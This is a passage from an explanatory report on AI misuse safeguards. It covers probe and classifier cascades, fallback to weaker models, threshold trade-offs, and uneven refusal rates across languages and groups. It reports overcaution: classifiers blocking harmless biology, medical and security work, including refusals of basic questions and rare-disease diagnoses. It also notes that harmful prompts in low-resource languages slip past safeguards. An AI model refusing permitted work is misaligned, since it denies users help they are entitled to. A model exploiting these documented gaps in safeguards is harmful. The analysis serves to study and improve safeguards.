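| Probe first | A probe on everything, a classifier on about 5.5 percent | 3.5 |

Anthropic says the extra compute needed to run its safeguards fell from 23.7 percent in the first published system to about 1 percent. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent is about 0.8 percent. The match is only approximate because the 23.7 percent came from a slightly different set of classifiers guarding a different model. Anthropic calculated the 1 percent for traffic on Claude Opus 4, a large model, and any given classifier adds a smaller percentage when the model it guards uses more compute.

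### How OpenAI and Google arrange their checks

OpenAI also screens everything using little compute and examines a fraction closely. Its fast classifiers detect only whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic's probe detects signs of a harmful exchange. If any classifier flags the conversation, a second model, which OpenAI calls a *safety reasoner*, classifies the answer using a written list of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk.

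In the bread example, OpenAI's first check would forward the baker, the brewer and the historian of wheat to the safety reasoner, which would tell them apart. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising bad intent, so a classifier that uses little compute is less likely to get it wrong. The drawback is that the safety reasoner, which uses more compute, has to read every conversation on the topic, and a great many of Astra's users write software. In both designs, an exchange that the first check misses never reaches the second.

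Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has also used classifiers that read the model's activations, as Anthropic's probes do. In higher-risk uses, they can pause an answer partway through while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it isn't, the answer resumes, so a false alarm causes a short wait instead of a refusal. Activation patterns differ between models, so both OpenAI's classifiers and Anthropic's probes have to be retrained for each new model, whereas a classifier that reads only text can be reused with little change.

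OpenAI trains the biology refusals separately from the classifiers to try to "decorrelate" the safeguards, so that they don't fail on the same requests.

Google developed probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash and report that the work informed the probes Google now runs on the public versions of Gemini. They tested the probes only on users' prompts, not on the model's responses. Cybersecurity is a hard subject for a probe because attack and defence overlap and because it resembles everyday programming.

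The researchers' main difficulty was detecting harmful requests in long prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several large pieces of software, and a harmful request may occupy only a few lines. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of the attacks in very long prompts, because the harmless text lowered the average. The researchers' preferred design averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest-scoring window, so adding harmless text doesn't lower the score. It missed about 3 percent. Training the probe on very long prompts was another option, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold.

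Google's cascade allows a prompt if the probe's score falls below a low threshold, treats it as an attack if the score exceeds a high one, and sends only the uncertain prompts in between to a language model. In the tests, sending about 8 percent of prompts to the language model produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone. A cheaper setting also beat the language model at about a fiftieth of its cost. However, the margins of error were wide, and those of many alternatives overlapped.

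Unlike Anthropic's system, this one can rule against the user based on a probe alone, if the probe is confident enough. To limit false alarms, Kramár and colleagues set the threshold so that a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, reasoning that real attacks are very rare. They also report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, a more modest conclusion than Anthropic's. The two results are hard to compare because theirs concerns prompts about cyberattacks, while Anthropic's concerns whole exchanges about weapons.

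### The nuclear classifier

A company can't easily write its own rules for blocking nuclear weapons requests, because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret. Anthropic therefore built a classifier with the US Department of Energy's national laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was written so that the agency could share it outside government.

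Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, much as it turns a constitution into one. Testing the classifier was harder because the agency could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic could not share customers' conversations, so they used several hundred invented prompts. The classifier labelled 96.2 percent of the prompts correctly, flagging 94.8 percent of the worrying ones and none of the harmless ones.

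These figures are a weaker guide to real use than they seem. If every error was a missed prompt, about 73 percent of the test prompts must have been worrying ones, whereas hardly any are in real traffic. The false-positive rate matters most there, and a small test can't measure a low rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless prompts would flag 30,000 of a million harmless conversations, but it has about a 5 percent chance of flagging none in a test of 100 harmless prompts.

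Anthropic deployed the classifier experimentally on a share of Claude's traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations that only discussed news from the Middle East. A separate tool that summarises several flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged worrying prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, though professional testers may write more obviously suspicious prompts than a careful attacker would.

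### Passing the request to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request, most systems refuse it. Anthropic's Fable models usually pass it to a less capable model instead. As of Fable 5.2, flagged requests about biology, chemistry and the development of advanced AI go to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity go to the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get only a refusal.

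When Fable's classifiers flag a request, Anthropic's apps automatically run it on the Opus model instead, show a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, because the flagged request is still part of the conversation and the classifiers would probably flag it again. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a switch with text that someone else wrote.

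A classifier may also flag an answer while Claude Fable 5 is still writing it. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), the system then keeps the partial text, marks where Fable stopped, and has the weaker model continue from there. Classifiers still need to catch dangerous answers early, because the user keeps whatever Fable wrote before the flag.

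Companies that build Fable into their own software must ask for fallback to a weaker model in every request. If a programmer forgets this in one part of a product, that part returns a bare refusal when a request is flagged. When several agents work on a task together, only the one whose request was flagged moves to the weaker model. The weaker model can also refuse, and then the user gets no answer.

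When a flagged request falls back to an older model, an attacker loses the uplift from the newer model's dangerous abilities, but a user with a harmless question still gets an answer. For a question about blood-test results, that answer may be only slightly worse. Because mistaken flags harm users less, the developer can use a classifier that flags more requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, and says the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

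Passing flagged requests to a weaker model is only as safe as that model. Opus 5 is capable and has its own classifiers, and Anthropic has it pass some cybersecurity requests, such as those for penetration testing, to Opus 4.8. The weaker model is also upgraded over time. Fable 5's flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8 at launch, but to Opus 5 by August. Each such upgrade gives better answers to people the classifier stopped by mistake, but also to any attackers it stopped correctly.

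## Where the line is drawn, and the harmless requests it blocks

A classifier will allow some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones wherever the developer sets its threshold, because some harmless requests look more dangerous than some dangerous ones.

In the bread example, suppose that 10,000 requests arrive and 100 of them really ask for help with baking. These invented figures show what three thresholds might do:

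| Block if the score is at least | Baking requests missed, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 400 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 20 more baking requests and blocks 45 more harmless ones, about two for each extra catch. Lowering it further to 0.2 catches only 8 more and blocks another 350, about 44 for each. The last few dangerous requests are the hardest to catch without blocking harmless ones because they look the most like ordinary requests.

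A developer that chooses 0.2 anyway adds a safety margin by blocking requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic explains that with a margin, a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. It made the margin much wider for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic's published false-positive figures include these deliberate blocks as well as errors. A reported drop could therefore mean that the classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or that the company has decided to block less. Better training can reduce both missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones, while moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other.

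The number of errors a developer can accept also depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation just after it responds. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had classified as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. That rate may be acceptable when a flag only marks a conversation for possible review. If each flag blocked the user, the same rate would interrupt 10,000 of every million harmless conversations.

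### Why most flags are probably mistakes

When Cunningham and colleagues tried their newest classifiers on a month of Claude's traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of requests, or 500 in every million. If one request in a million is dangerous and the system catches it, the other 499 flags are mistakes.

Only the 0.05 percent is a measurement. The single dangerous exchange and the perfect detection are assumptions, and the real share of dangerous requests is unknown. The general formula is

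P(dangerous | flagged) = r · π / (r · π + f · (1 − π))

where π is the share of exchanges that are dangerous, r is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. In the example, r is already 1, so a more sensitive classifier wouldn't help. For half the flags to be correct, f would have to fall to about one in a million, roughly 500 times lower than it is. If 100 exchanges in the million were dangerous instead of one, and the classifier caught them all, 400 of the 500 flags would still be mistakes.

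A single flag is therefore weak evidence about the person who sent the request. It may justify passing one question to a weaker model, but closing an account requires stronger evidence. The flag also depends only on what the text contains, not on why someone wrote it. A curious student who asks for something on the forbidden list is correctly flagged under the rules, but is no more dangerous than someone flagged by mistake.

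### Three rates that measure different things

Anthropic has published several easily confused figures for how often its classifiers intervene. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that classifiers raised the refusal rate on Claude's traffic 0.38 percentage points above the model's own rate. The 0.05 percent figure is the share of all requests that the newer system flagged between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. That system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, covered only CBRN weapons, and ran as a *shadow deployment*, meaning it scored real requests without acting on the results.

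The third figure comes from the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. A session may contain many exchanges, and the figure covers cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. Anthropic published it that day from what it called early data, so it doesn't describe how the wider public later used the model.

The December and June figures use different units, so they don't show that blocking rose a hundredfold. If every exchange had an independent 0.05 percent chance of a flag, a session of 100 exchanges would have a 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ chance of at least one, or about 4.9 percent. This isn't an estimate for Fable 5, because real flags cluster in conversations on particular subjects, but it shows how much counting by session instead of by exchange can raise the rate.

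Most of the fall from 0.38 to 0.05 percent came before Anthropic added the probes, so it should not be credited to the newest design. Cunningham and colleagues report that, among the older systems, the pair of separate classifiers refused 0.073 percent of live traffic, the exchange classifier 0.038 percent, and the two-stage cascade 0.036 percent. The last two rates are slightly lower than the newest system's.

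### Who gets the blocks

The fallback rate can be low across all users but high for people who work in a restricted field. Suppose that 3 percent of sessions concern biology and that 90 percent of those fall back to a weaker model, compared with 1 percent of all other sessions. The overall rate is 0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.01, or about 3.7 percent, so Anthropic could truthfully report "less than 5 percent" even though most biology sessions were affected. These proportions are invented, but at launch Anthropic did send most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model.

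Whether a classifier fires can also depend more on where someone works than on what they ask. The news site Silicon Canals reported that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, saw the biology classifier fire at the start of new programming sessions, including some where the only input was "Hello". Fable's classifiers also check files and saved memory, so a greeting sent from a folder of epidemiology files could be mistaken for a biology request, but Silicon Canals doesn't establish that this was the cause.

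Security workers have a similar problem. Anthropic says its false-positive rates were lowest in biology, distillation and AI development as of September 2026, which implies they were higher in cybersecurity. Programmers also tend to use the model for long tasks, where one mistaken flag can interrupt hours of work. Constantin reported complaints over the summer that harmless requests had stopped sessions partway through a task.

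### Four categories of cybersecurity request

Anthropic did not try to block all cybersecurity work on Fable 5. It trained the classifiers to distinguish four categories.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust |
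| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that anyone can reach over the internet | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Installing security updates | Allow, and treat any block as a probable false positive |

Prohibited tasks help attackers much more than they help defenders, though Anthropic admits that defenders regularly do some of them, such as evading detection software. High-risk tasks are part of a security professional's normal work. Whether one is legitimate or criminal depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and a classifier can't reliably determine either from the text of a request.

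Some of the boundaries are very fine. Taking a malicious program apart to see how it works is benign use, but debugging one is prohibited. An analyst studying how a malicious program works could easily ask a follow-up question that looks like a request to debug it.

Searching for software flaws counted as high-risk only when other available models couldn't find them, so the classifier had to judge how hard a flaw was to find, perhaps before anyone had found it. The classifier Anthropic added after the government suspension in June flagged more harmless requests from ordinary programmers.

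In September, Anthropic changed the rule. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new model could look for flaws in software. Fable 5.1 still passed requests to weaker models if they involved penetration testing, searching compiled programs for flaws, or writing exploits, which are programs that make use of flaws. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session on average. It described this as a reduction in false positives, but acknowledged that part of it came from permitting a task it used to block.

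### Biology from June to August

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced attackers might seek help with dangerous research that doesn't mention weapons, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. A similar ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

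Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, knowing that this would catch many harmless questions. Silicon Canals describes tests by journalists at The Verge and Business Insider in which Fable 5 sent questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer to Opus 4.8, along with "What are mitochondria". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports losing access to Fable after asking "What is protein?", then getting a normal answer to the same question soon afterwards. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

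People are more likely to post an absurd refusal than a good answer, so these anecdotes can't establish how often harmless requests were refused. They do show how far the margin extended, since a definition of protein gives an attacker nothing that a school textbook wouldn't.

On 6 August, Anthropic switched to the classifier it had retrained on a rewritten constitution. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent across its products. Users could expect Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms and teach biology, and health professionals could get more help with clinical work. Constantin quoted one observer's joking complaint that the model still refused basic questions about human reproduction.

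The 85 percent reduction is in all biology fallbacks, justified or not. If there were 1,000 before the change, there would be about 150 after it, but we can't tell from the figure how many of those 150 came from harmless requests. In September, Anthropic used the same figure more narrowly, for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

Anthropic also said it had verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but it didn't give the share of that content missed before or after the change. Outsiders can therefore see what users gained but can't tell whether the safeguard became weaker. The company's explanation is that the classifier now recognises finer differences between requests. This is plausible because the first version was so crude that it blocked harmless questions about mitochondria, which left a lot of room to improve without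 missing anything dangerous.

### What Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 still restrict

The August change did little for professional biologists. Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional research or drug development because dual-use work, including molecular design, still went to Opus 5. On its help page, which covers the November model, Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends against using any Fable model for professional biology. It also warns security workers to expect high fallback rates, though the models can help with routine security tasks.

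Repairing a weakened safeguard, as OpenAI did when it adjusted GPT-6.2's refusal boundaries, may also hinder legitimate users, because a stricter boundary normally blocks more harmless requests.

Comparing the same model with and without a set of safeguards shows more directly than complaints do how much those safeguards reduce its usefulness. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic reported that Mythos scored 60.9 percent and Fable 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on programming tasks they carry out as agents. When Fable's safeguards flagged a cybersecurity task, Opus 4.8 completed it.

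The gap of about 5 points is a rough estimate of what users lose on that mix of tasks, even with fallback. It comes from Anthropic's own tests, and the company gives no margin of error for this benchmark. The loss would be smaller for a user who never does security work and far larger for a penetration tester. Fallback also makes the loss look smaller in the score, because the weaker model can still complete many tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, Anthropic instead counted every task in which the safeguards intervened as a failure.

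### The case for a wide margin

The argument for a wide margin starts from how unequal the two kinds of error are. Let p be the chance that a request is dangerous, M the expected harm from answering a dangerous request, and B the harm from blocking a harmless one. Blocking does less expected harm than answering if

p · M > (1 − p) · B, or equivalently p > B / (B + M)

If M is 10,000 times B, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. Nearly everything it blocks will then be harmless, but blocking is still the right choice. So the base-rate calculation doesn't by itself show that a safeguard is too strict.

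A margin also makes jailbreaks less useful. Anthropic points out that many of them shift the classifier's boundary only a little. In the bread example, suppose the classifier also blocks questions about toasters. Someone whose jailbreak gets slightly past the boundary can learn about toasters but still can't get a recipe. Without the margin, the same jailbreak might have gotten them the recipe. The margin doesn't protect against a universal jailbreak.

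If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5 until it had refined the biology classifier, biologists would still have had no access to the model's biology in the meantime, and everyone else would have had to wait for the rest of the model. The wide margin therefore left biologists little worse off than a delay would have. Anthropic could also narrow the margin later, but it could not take back a dangerous answer.

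That defence is strong for the first two months and weaker after that. It also assumes that a delay was the only alternative. If Anthropic could have launched with a classifier as precise as the August version by starting the work earlier, the health questions were blocked because of its schedule rather than the danger. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch, which suggests that staff time was one of the limits.

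### Lost research and defence as a safety cost

Critics of wide margins can accept the formula but dispute its inputs. M is the damage from an attack multiplied by the chance that one answer makes the difference, which may be tiny when the attacker needs many answers or could get the same one elsewhere. B, the loss from a wrongful block, can be more than a minor annoyance. Suppose an attack would do $10 billion of damage and a dangerous answer has a one in a million chance of leading to one. M is then $10,000. If a wrongful block costs the user $1, the developer should block any request with more than a 0.01 percent chance of being dangerous. If the user is a researcher who loses $100 of work, the threshold rises to about 1 percent. These amounts are hypothetical, and developers have published nothing that would let an outsider replace them with real ones.

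A biology safeguard also blocks some work on defences against the harm it is meant to prevent. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Some ordinary medicines also began with dangerous substances. Captopril, which treats high blood pressure, came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocks virology and toxicology is therefore likely to slow some of the people who would respond to an outbreak.

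Anthropic's own results suggest that the loss could be considerable. The company reports that its protein-design experts sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. In later tests, Mythos 5.1 designed molecules meant to attach to 12 biological targets, and nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 percent. The safeguards withhold these capabilities from Fable's users because a model that can help scientists this much could also help an attacker.

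The critics have a stronger case in cybersecurity, because defenders can often act on the same information faster and more widely than attackers. Anthropic accepts the security profession's long-standing view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly does more good than harm, and notes that the US government shares it. A safeguard that stops a programmer from finding a flaw leaves it for someone else to find. In September, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to search for flaws, in effect conceding that its earlier restriction had hindered defenders too much, at least for that task.

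Users who are blocked too often can also switch to another model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests among AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The article gives no figures. If these users move to a model with weaker protections, the wide margin reduces Anthropic's sales without making misuse any harder.

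Frequent mistaken blocks may even make attackers harder to notice. Anthropic tells users on its help page that if a request falls back, editing the message and trying again often helps. That is sensible advice for someone with a question about blood tests, but people probing the safeguards also reword their requests. As more harmless users do so, repeated rewording becomes weaker evidence of an attack.

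## Whether refusals fall unequally on different users and views

Safeguards may also burden some groups more than others. Critics say that models refuse the same request more often from some users, that safeguards work differently across languages and dialects, and that refusals favour one political side. Researchers can test each claim by repeating a request and changing only the user's stated identity, the language or the political side. Nearly all such studies examine refusal training on ordinary sensitive subjects, not the classifiers that guard against weapons and cyberattacks.

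### The same request from different people

The largest recent test, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), examines requests for help in gaining power or taking it from someone else, such as winning a licence that a competitor holds. It collected 495,936 responses from 24 US and Chinese models. One part swapped the nationalities of the user and the person who would lose out. Refusal rates on the two sides of the US–China divide differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Individual models leaned one way or the other more than chance would explain, but only on requests that shifted power. Telling the model that the user was an AI agent had a larger effect, roughly doubling the odds of refusal on those requests.

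In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small open-weight models to complete 2,219 sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was a Black man than one who said he was a white man. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused anyone. But only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 "refusals" were explicit, and the white profile received the most of those. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Having to ask again is a burden, but the evasions are weak evidence that a safety rule was responsible.

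The same study reports that dialect nearly eliminated refusals, but the dialect prompts also left out the user's introduction. Prompts that stated a Black identity led to 630 evasions. Without an introduction, standard English led to 95, African American English to 116 and Singaporean English to 16, so most of the drop probably came from removing the introduction.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked 16 open-weight models to answer as one of 15 personas. When the task was to rate offensive text, Llama 2 13B wrongly refused 87 percent of the time, while Qwen2.5-32B never did. Black and white personas both led to more refusals than most others, so mentioning race may have mattered more than which race was mentioned. They concluded that the choice of model and task affected refusals more than the persona did, and that earlier work had probably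 overestimated persona effects.

The direction of the bias also varies. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), Claude was more likely to refuse jokes about bisexual people when the speaker was straight (an effect of +20 percent), while models were less likely to refuse blind speakers (−15.6 percent).

### Languages and dialects

A safeguard can fail speakers of a language by blocking their harmless requests or by letting harmful ones through. There is much more evidence of the second failure. A review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), cites a 2024 study in which prompts in languages with little training text were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as prompts in well-represented languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found large gaps between English and Somali refusal rates in small open-weight models.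 Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both refused all 100 harmful prompts in English, but in Somali Llama refused only 7 and Gemma 60.

Results for larger commercial models are less uniform. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses to harmful prompts in ten languages from 61 configurations, each a model with particular settings. GPT models were often weakest in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 configurations gave harmful answers most often in English, including every configuration of Grok and DeepSeek. Across its configurations, Grok failed on 22.0 percent of prompts in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. Many configurations share a model, so the 22 results are not independent. Prompts that were unusually hard to refuse in particular languages tended to concern physical harm, including theft and weapons, which is a reason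 to check weapons safeguards separately.

There is weaker evidence that models refuse harmless requests more often in some languages than in others. In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused nearly half of a set of harmless prompts, but with no clear gap between English and African languages. They did give more irrelevant or incoherent answers in African languages. *HealMed* (2026) reports that GPT-4o refused 1.5 percent of medical questions in Swahili (6 of 400 responses), 2.0 percent in Zulu (8 of 400) and none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent across nine languages. Martorell and colleagues found that average refusal rates in eight languages were within 5 percentage points of each other, although individual models refused considerably more often in some languages than in others.

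Tests of separate classifiers are more relevant to weapons safeguards. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators in five English dialects. One filter's error rate on harmless prompts was 28 percentage points higher in Chicano English than in standard American English. The researchers ruled out unusual spelling as the cause by testing prompts with a similar number of typing errors. Indian English showed almost no gap. Weapons classifiers screen for very different content, but these results show that a classifier can wrongly flag harmless prompts because of their dialect.

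### Political refusals and the "woke AI" order

A model's answers can lean politically even if its refusals don't. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), the seven leading models tested all started on the progressive side of social questions, but they shifted in whichever direction the researchers asked them to.

Refusals can also be uneven without favouring the left or the right. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that 11 models refused to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for one. Three models accounted for most of this difference, and the supporting side was left-wing on some topics and right-wing on others. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models paired prompts about international conflicts. Qwen3.5-397B fully refused only one of the two prompts in 12.2 percent of pairs, GPT-OSS-120B did so in 3.8 percent, and two other models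 never did.

Developers run similar tests. Anthropic (2026) gives Claude 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair are written from opposing political perspectives, and another Claude model grades whether the answers are equally thorough. When customers' software used the models directly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9 percent, compared with 86.2 percent for Sonnet 5, and refused less often than Sonnet 5 did. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts unjustified refusals as one of five forms of political bias.

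These scores depend on the grader. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample for an earlier version of the test, the largest disagreement was over Meta's Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted answers that sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) also quotes Anthropic conceding that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

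The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires the language models that US federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as "one of the most pervasive and destructive" of the ideologies that distort AI output. The Office of Management and Budget issued instructions in December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). GovExec (2025) reports that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies and also had to review existing contracts. National security systems are exempt, though the memo encourages compliance, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

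The order is a poor model of neutrality because it names only one side's ideology as a leading example of bias, though supporters can argue that a government may refuse to buy a product that pushes political views on the officials who use it. Hickok (2026) objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and does too little to scrutinise existing contracts. Without an agreed measure, a vendor can also choose a test its model passes. The dispute has little to do with weapons classifiers. No published study shows that these classifiers treat conservatives and progressives differently, and apparently nobody has tested whether they do.

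### The closest evidence on weapons safeguards

Two studies from 2026 examine refusals in biology, though neither varies who is asking. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used 141 protein-design prompts in matched sets of three. Within each set, the task stayed the same, but the target protein changed from an ordinary human one to one linked to a dangerous organism or toxin. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. The developer's home country did not predict refusal, but the odds of refusal were about 21 times as high with Anthropic's models as with others. Nearly all of the refusals from Anthropic's models had the same recorded reason, which suggests that a filter around the model, rather than the model itself, caused them. A scientist's choice of AI supplier could therefore affect the chance of refusal far more than the user's identity did in the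 other studies.

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues found in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) that Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 requests to diagnose a rare disease from a patient's symptoms. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused none. When the researchers reworded the prompt neutrally, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115.

The paper also breaks refusals down by source, and its counts match this second run. Fable refused 99.7 percent of cases from a collection dominated by severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, but 48.8 percent from a smaller collection, where most of the cases it answered were autoimmune diseases in adults. A classifier can therefore disadvantage one group of patients without any information about who is asking. The refusals may also have affected medical students more than practising doctors. On a medical licensing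 test, 92.3 percent of the questions Fable refused came from the basic-science stage, compared with 45.1 percent of those it answered. The study appeared in July, before Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, so these rates no longer describe the product.

### How bias could enter a weapons classifier

A classifier can be biased even if the people who write its rules do not intend it. Anthropic's classifiers train mostly on conversations generated by a language model, so they learn to recognize harmless and dangerous requests as that model writes them. If nearly all the harmless examples read like questions from a fluent American student, the classifier may learn to treat other ways of writing as suspicious.

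The translated examples widen coverage, but a translated English question may differ from what a native speaker would ask. Translation quality is unlikely to explain most of a gap between languages, since Zhang and colleagues found that it explained only about 1 percent of the variation in their prompt-specific language gaps, though a few severe mistranslations produced extreme results.

A classifier trained on few examples in a language will also be less reliable in that language. If it tends to give unfamiliar text high scores, it will block more harmless requests, and if it tends to give low scores, it will miss more dangerous ones. Missing dangerous requests matters more as models improve in other languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports that Fable 5.2's score in Swahili is 99.2 percent of its score in English, so an attacker who switched languages to avoid a classifier would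 lose very little of the model's ability.

Some forbidden topics are also part of ordinary life in particular places and jobs. The nuclear classifier mistakenly flagged Middle East news, for instance, which probably affected people from the region more than most. Weidener and colleagues placed a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in their middle risk category, but doctors in many poorer countries routinely treat tuberculosis. Fable's classifiers also read saved memory, so a note there about a user's nationality or employer could affect the score, though there is no public evidence on whether it does.

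Bias can also enter through refusal training, which often uses a *reward model* trained to imitate graders' preferences. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were on average 4 percent less accurate at matching human preferences for African American Language than for mainstream white English, and often scored the latter higher. This bias could affect how a model responds to a dialect even if the classifiers treat everyone alike.

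### What an audit would need to measure

Developers appear to have published no error rates for weapons classifiers by language, nationality, profession or political view. The table of contents of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 lists tests of political even-handedness, social stereotypes and multilingual ability, but no section on classifier errors by group. The closest disclosure is in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), where the developers of an open-weight model report that it refused less often in weapons tests in the one low-resource language they tried. That result concerns the model's refusal training, not a classifier.

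Overall rates can't fill this gap, because they can hide frequent blocking of one language's speakers just as they can for biologists.

To measure such disparities, an auditor would send matched harmless and dangerous requests through the classifier, changing only the language, dialect, stated nationality, profession or political view. Native speakers would write some of the requests, and the auditor would record whether each refusal came from the classifier or the model. The study by Martorell and colleagues is a useful template because they swapped nationalities in both directions, included requests that shifted no power, and compared two neutral countries to see how much difference arose by chance.

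Such an audit would be large because flags are rare. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between a flag rate of 0.05 percent in one group and 0.1 percent in another, at the usual significance level, an auditor would need roughly 47,000 harmless requests from each group. The auditor could detect differences with fewer requests by choosing ones close to the classifier's boundary, but this would not show how often ordinary users are affected. A developer could learn much of this for different languages by breaking down the flags on its existing traffic by language and having people check a sample.

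Developers could safely publish false-positive rates for each group. Miss rates are more sensitive because attackers could use them to choose which language to write in, so an independent auditor or government body could examine those rates in private.

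## Wider access for verified users

Under *trusted access*, a developer checks who a customer is and what work they do, then loosens some of the safeguards for them. A person's job and legal authority can be good reasons to answer a request that the developer would refuse from a stranger. For example, a penetration tester and a criminal may send a model the same request, but only the tester has the system owner's permission. It is still unfair for a safeguard to refuse people because of their nationality or dialect.

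Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous biology tasks look like ordinary research, so the developer needs evidence from outside the conversation.

### The same question from a virologist and a stranger

Suppose a hospital virologist whom Anthropic has verified and an unverified user both ask Claude Fable 5.2 how to improve the yield of a virus grown for a vaccine. The classifier treats both requests as dual-use virology and passes them to a weaker model. Because she is verified, the virologist can ask Claude Mythos instead, with looser safeguards for her field.

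Invented figures show why a developer might treat verified and unverified users differently. Suppose that 1 in 5,000 unverified people who send a given question means harm, that answering that person does $10,000 of expected damage, and that blocking a harmless person causes $1 of inconvenience. Answering an unverified person then does $2 of harm on average, while blocking them does about $1, so the developer should block them.

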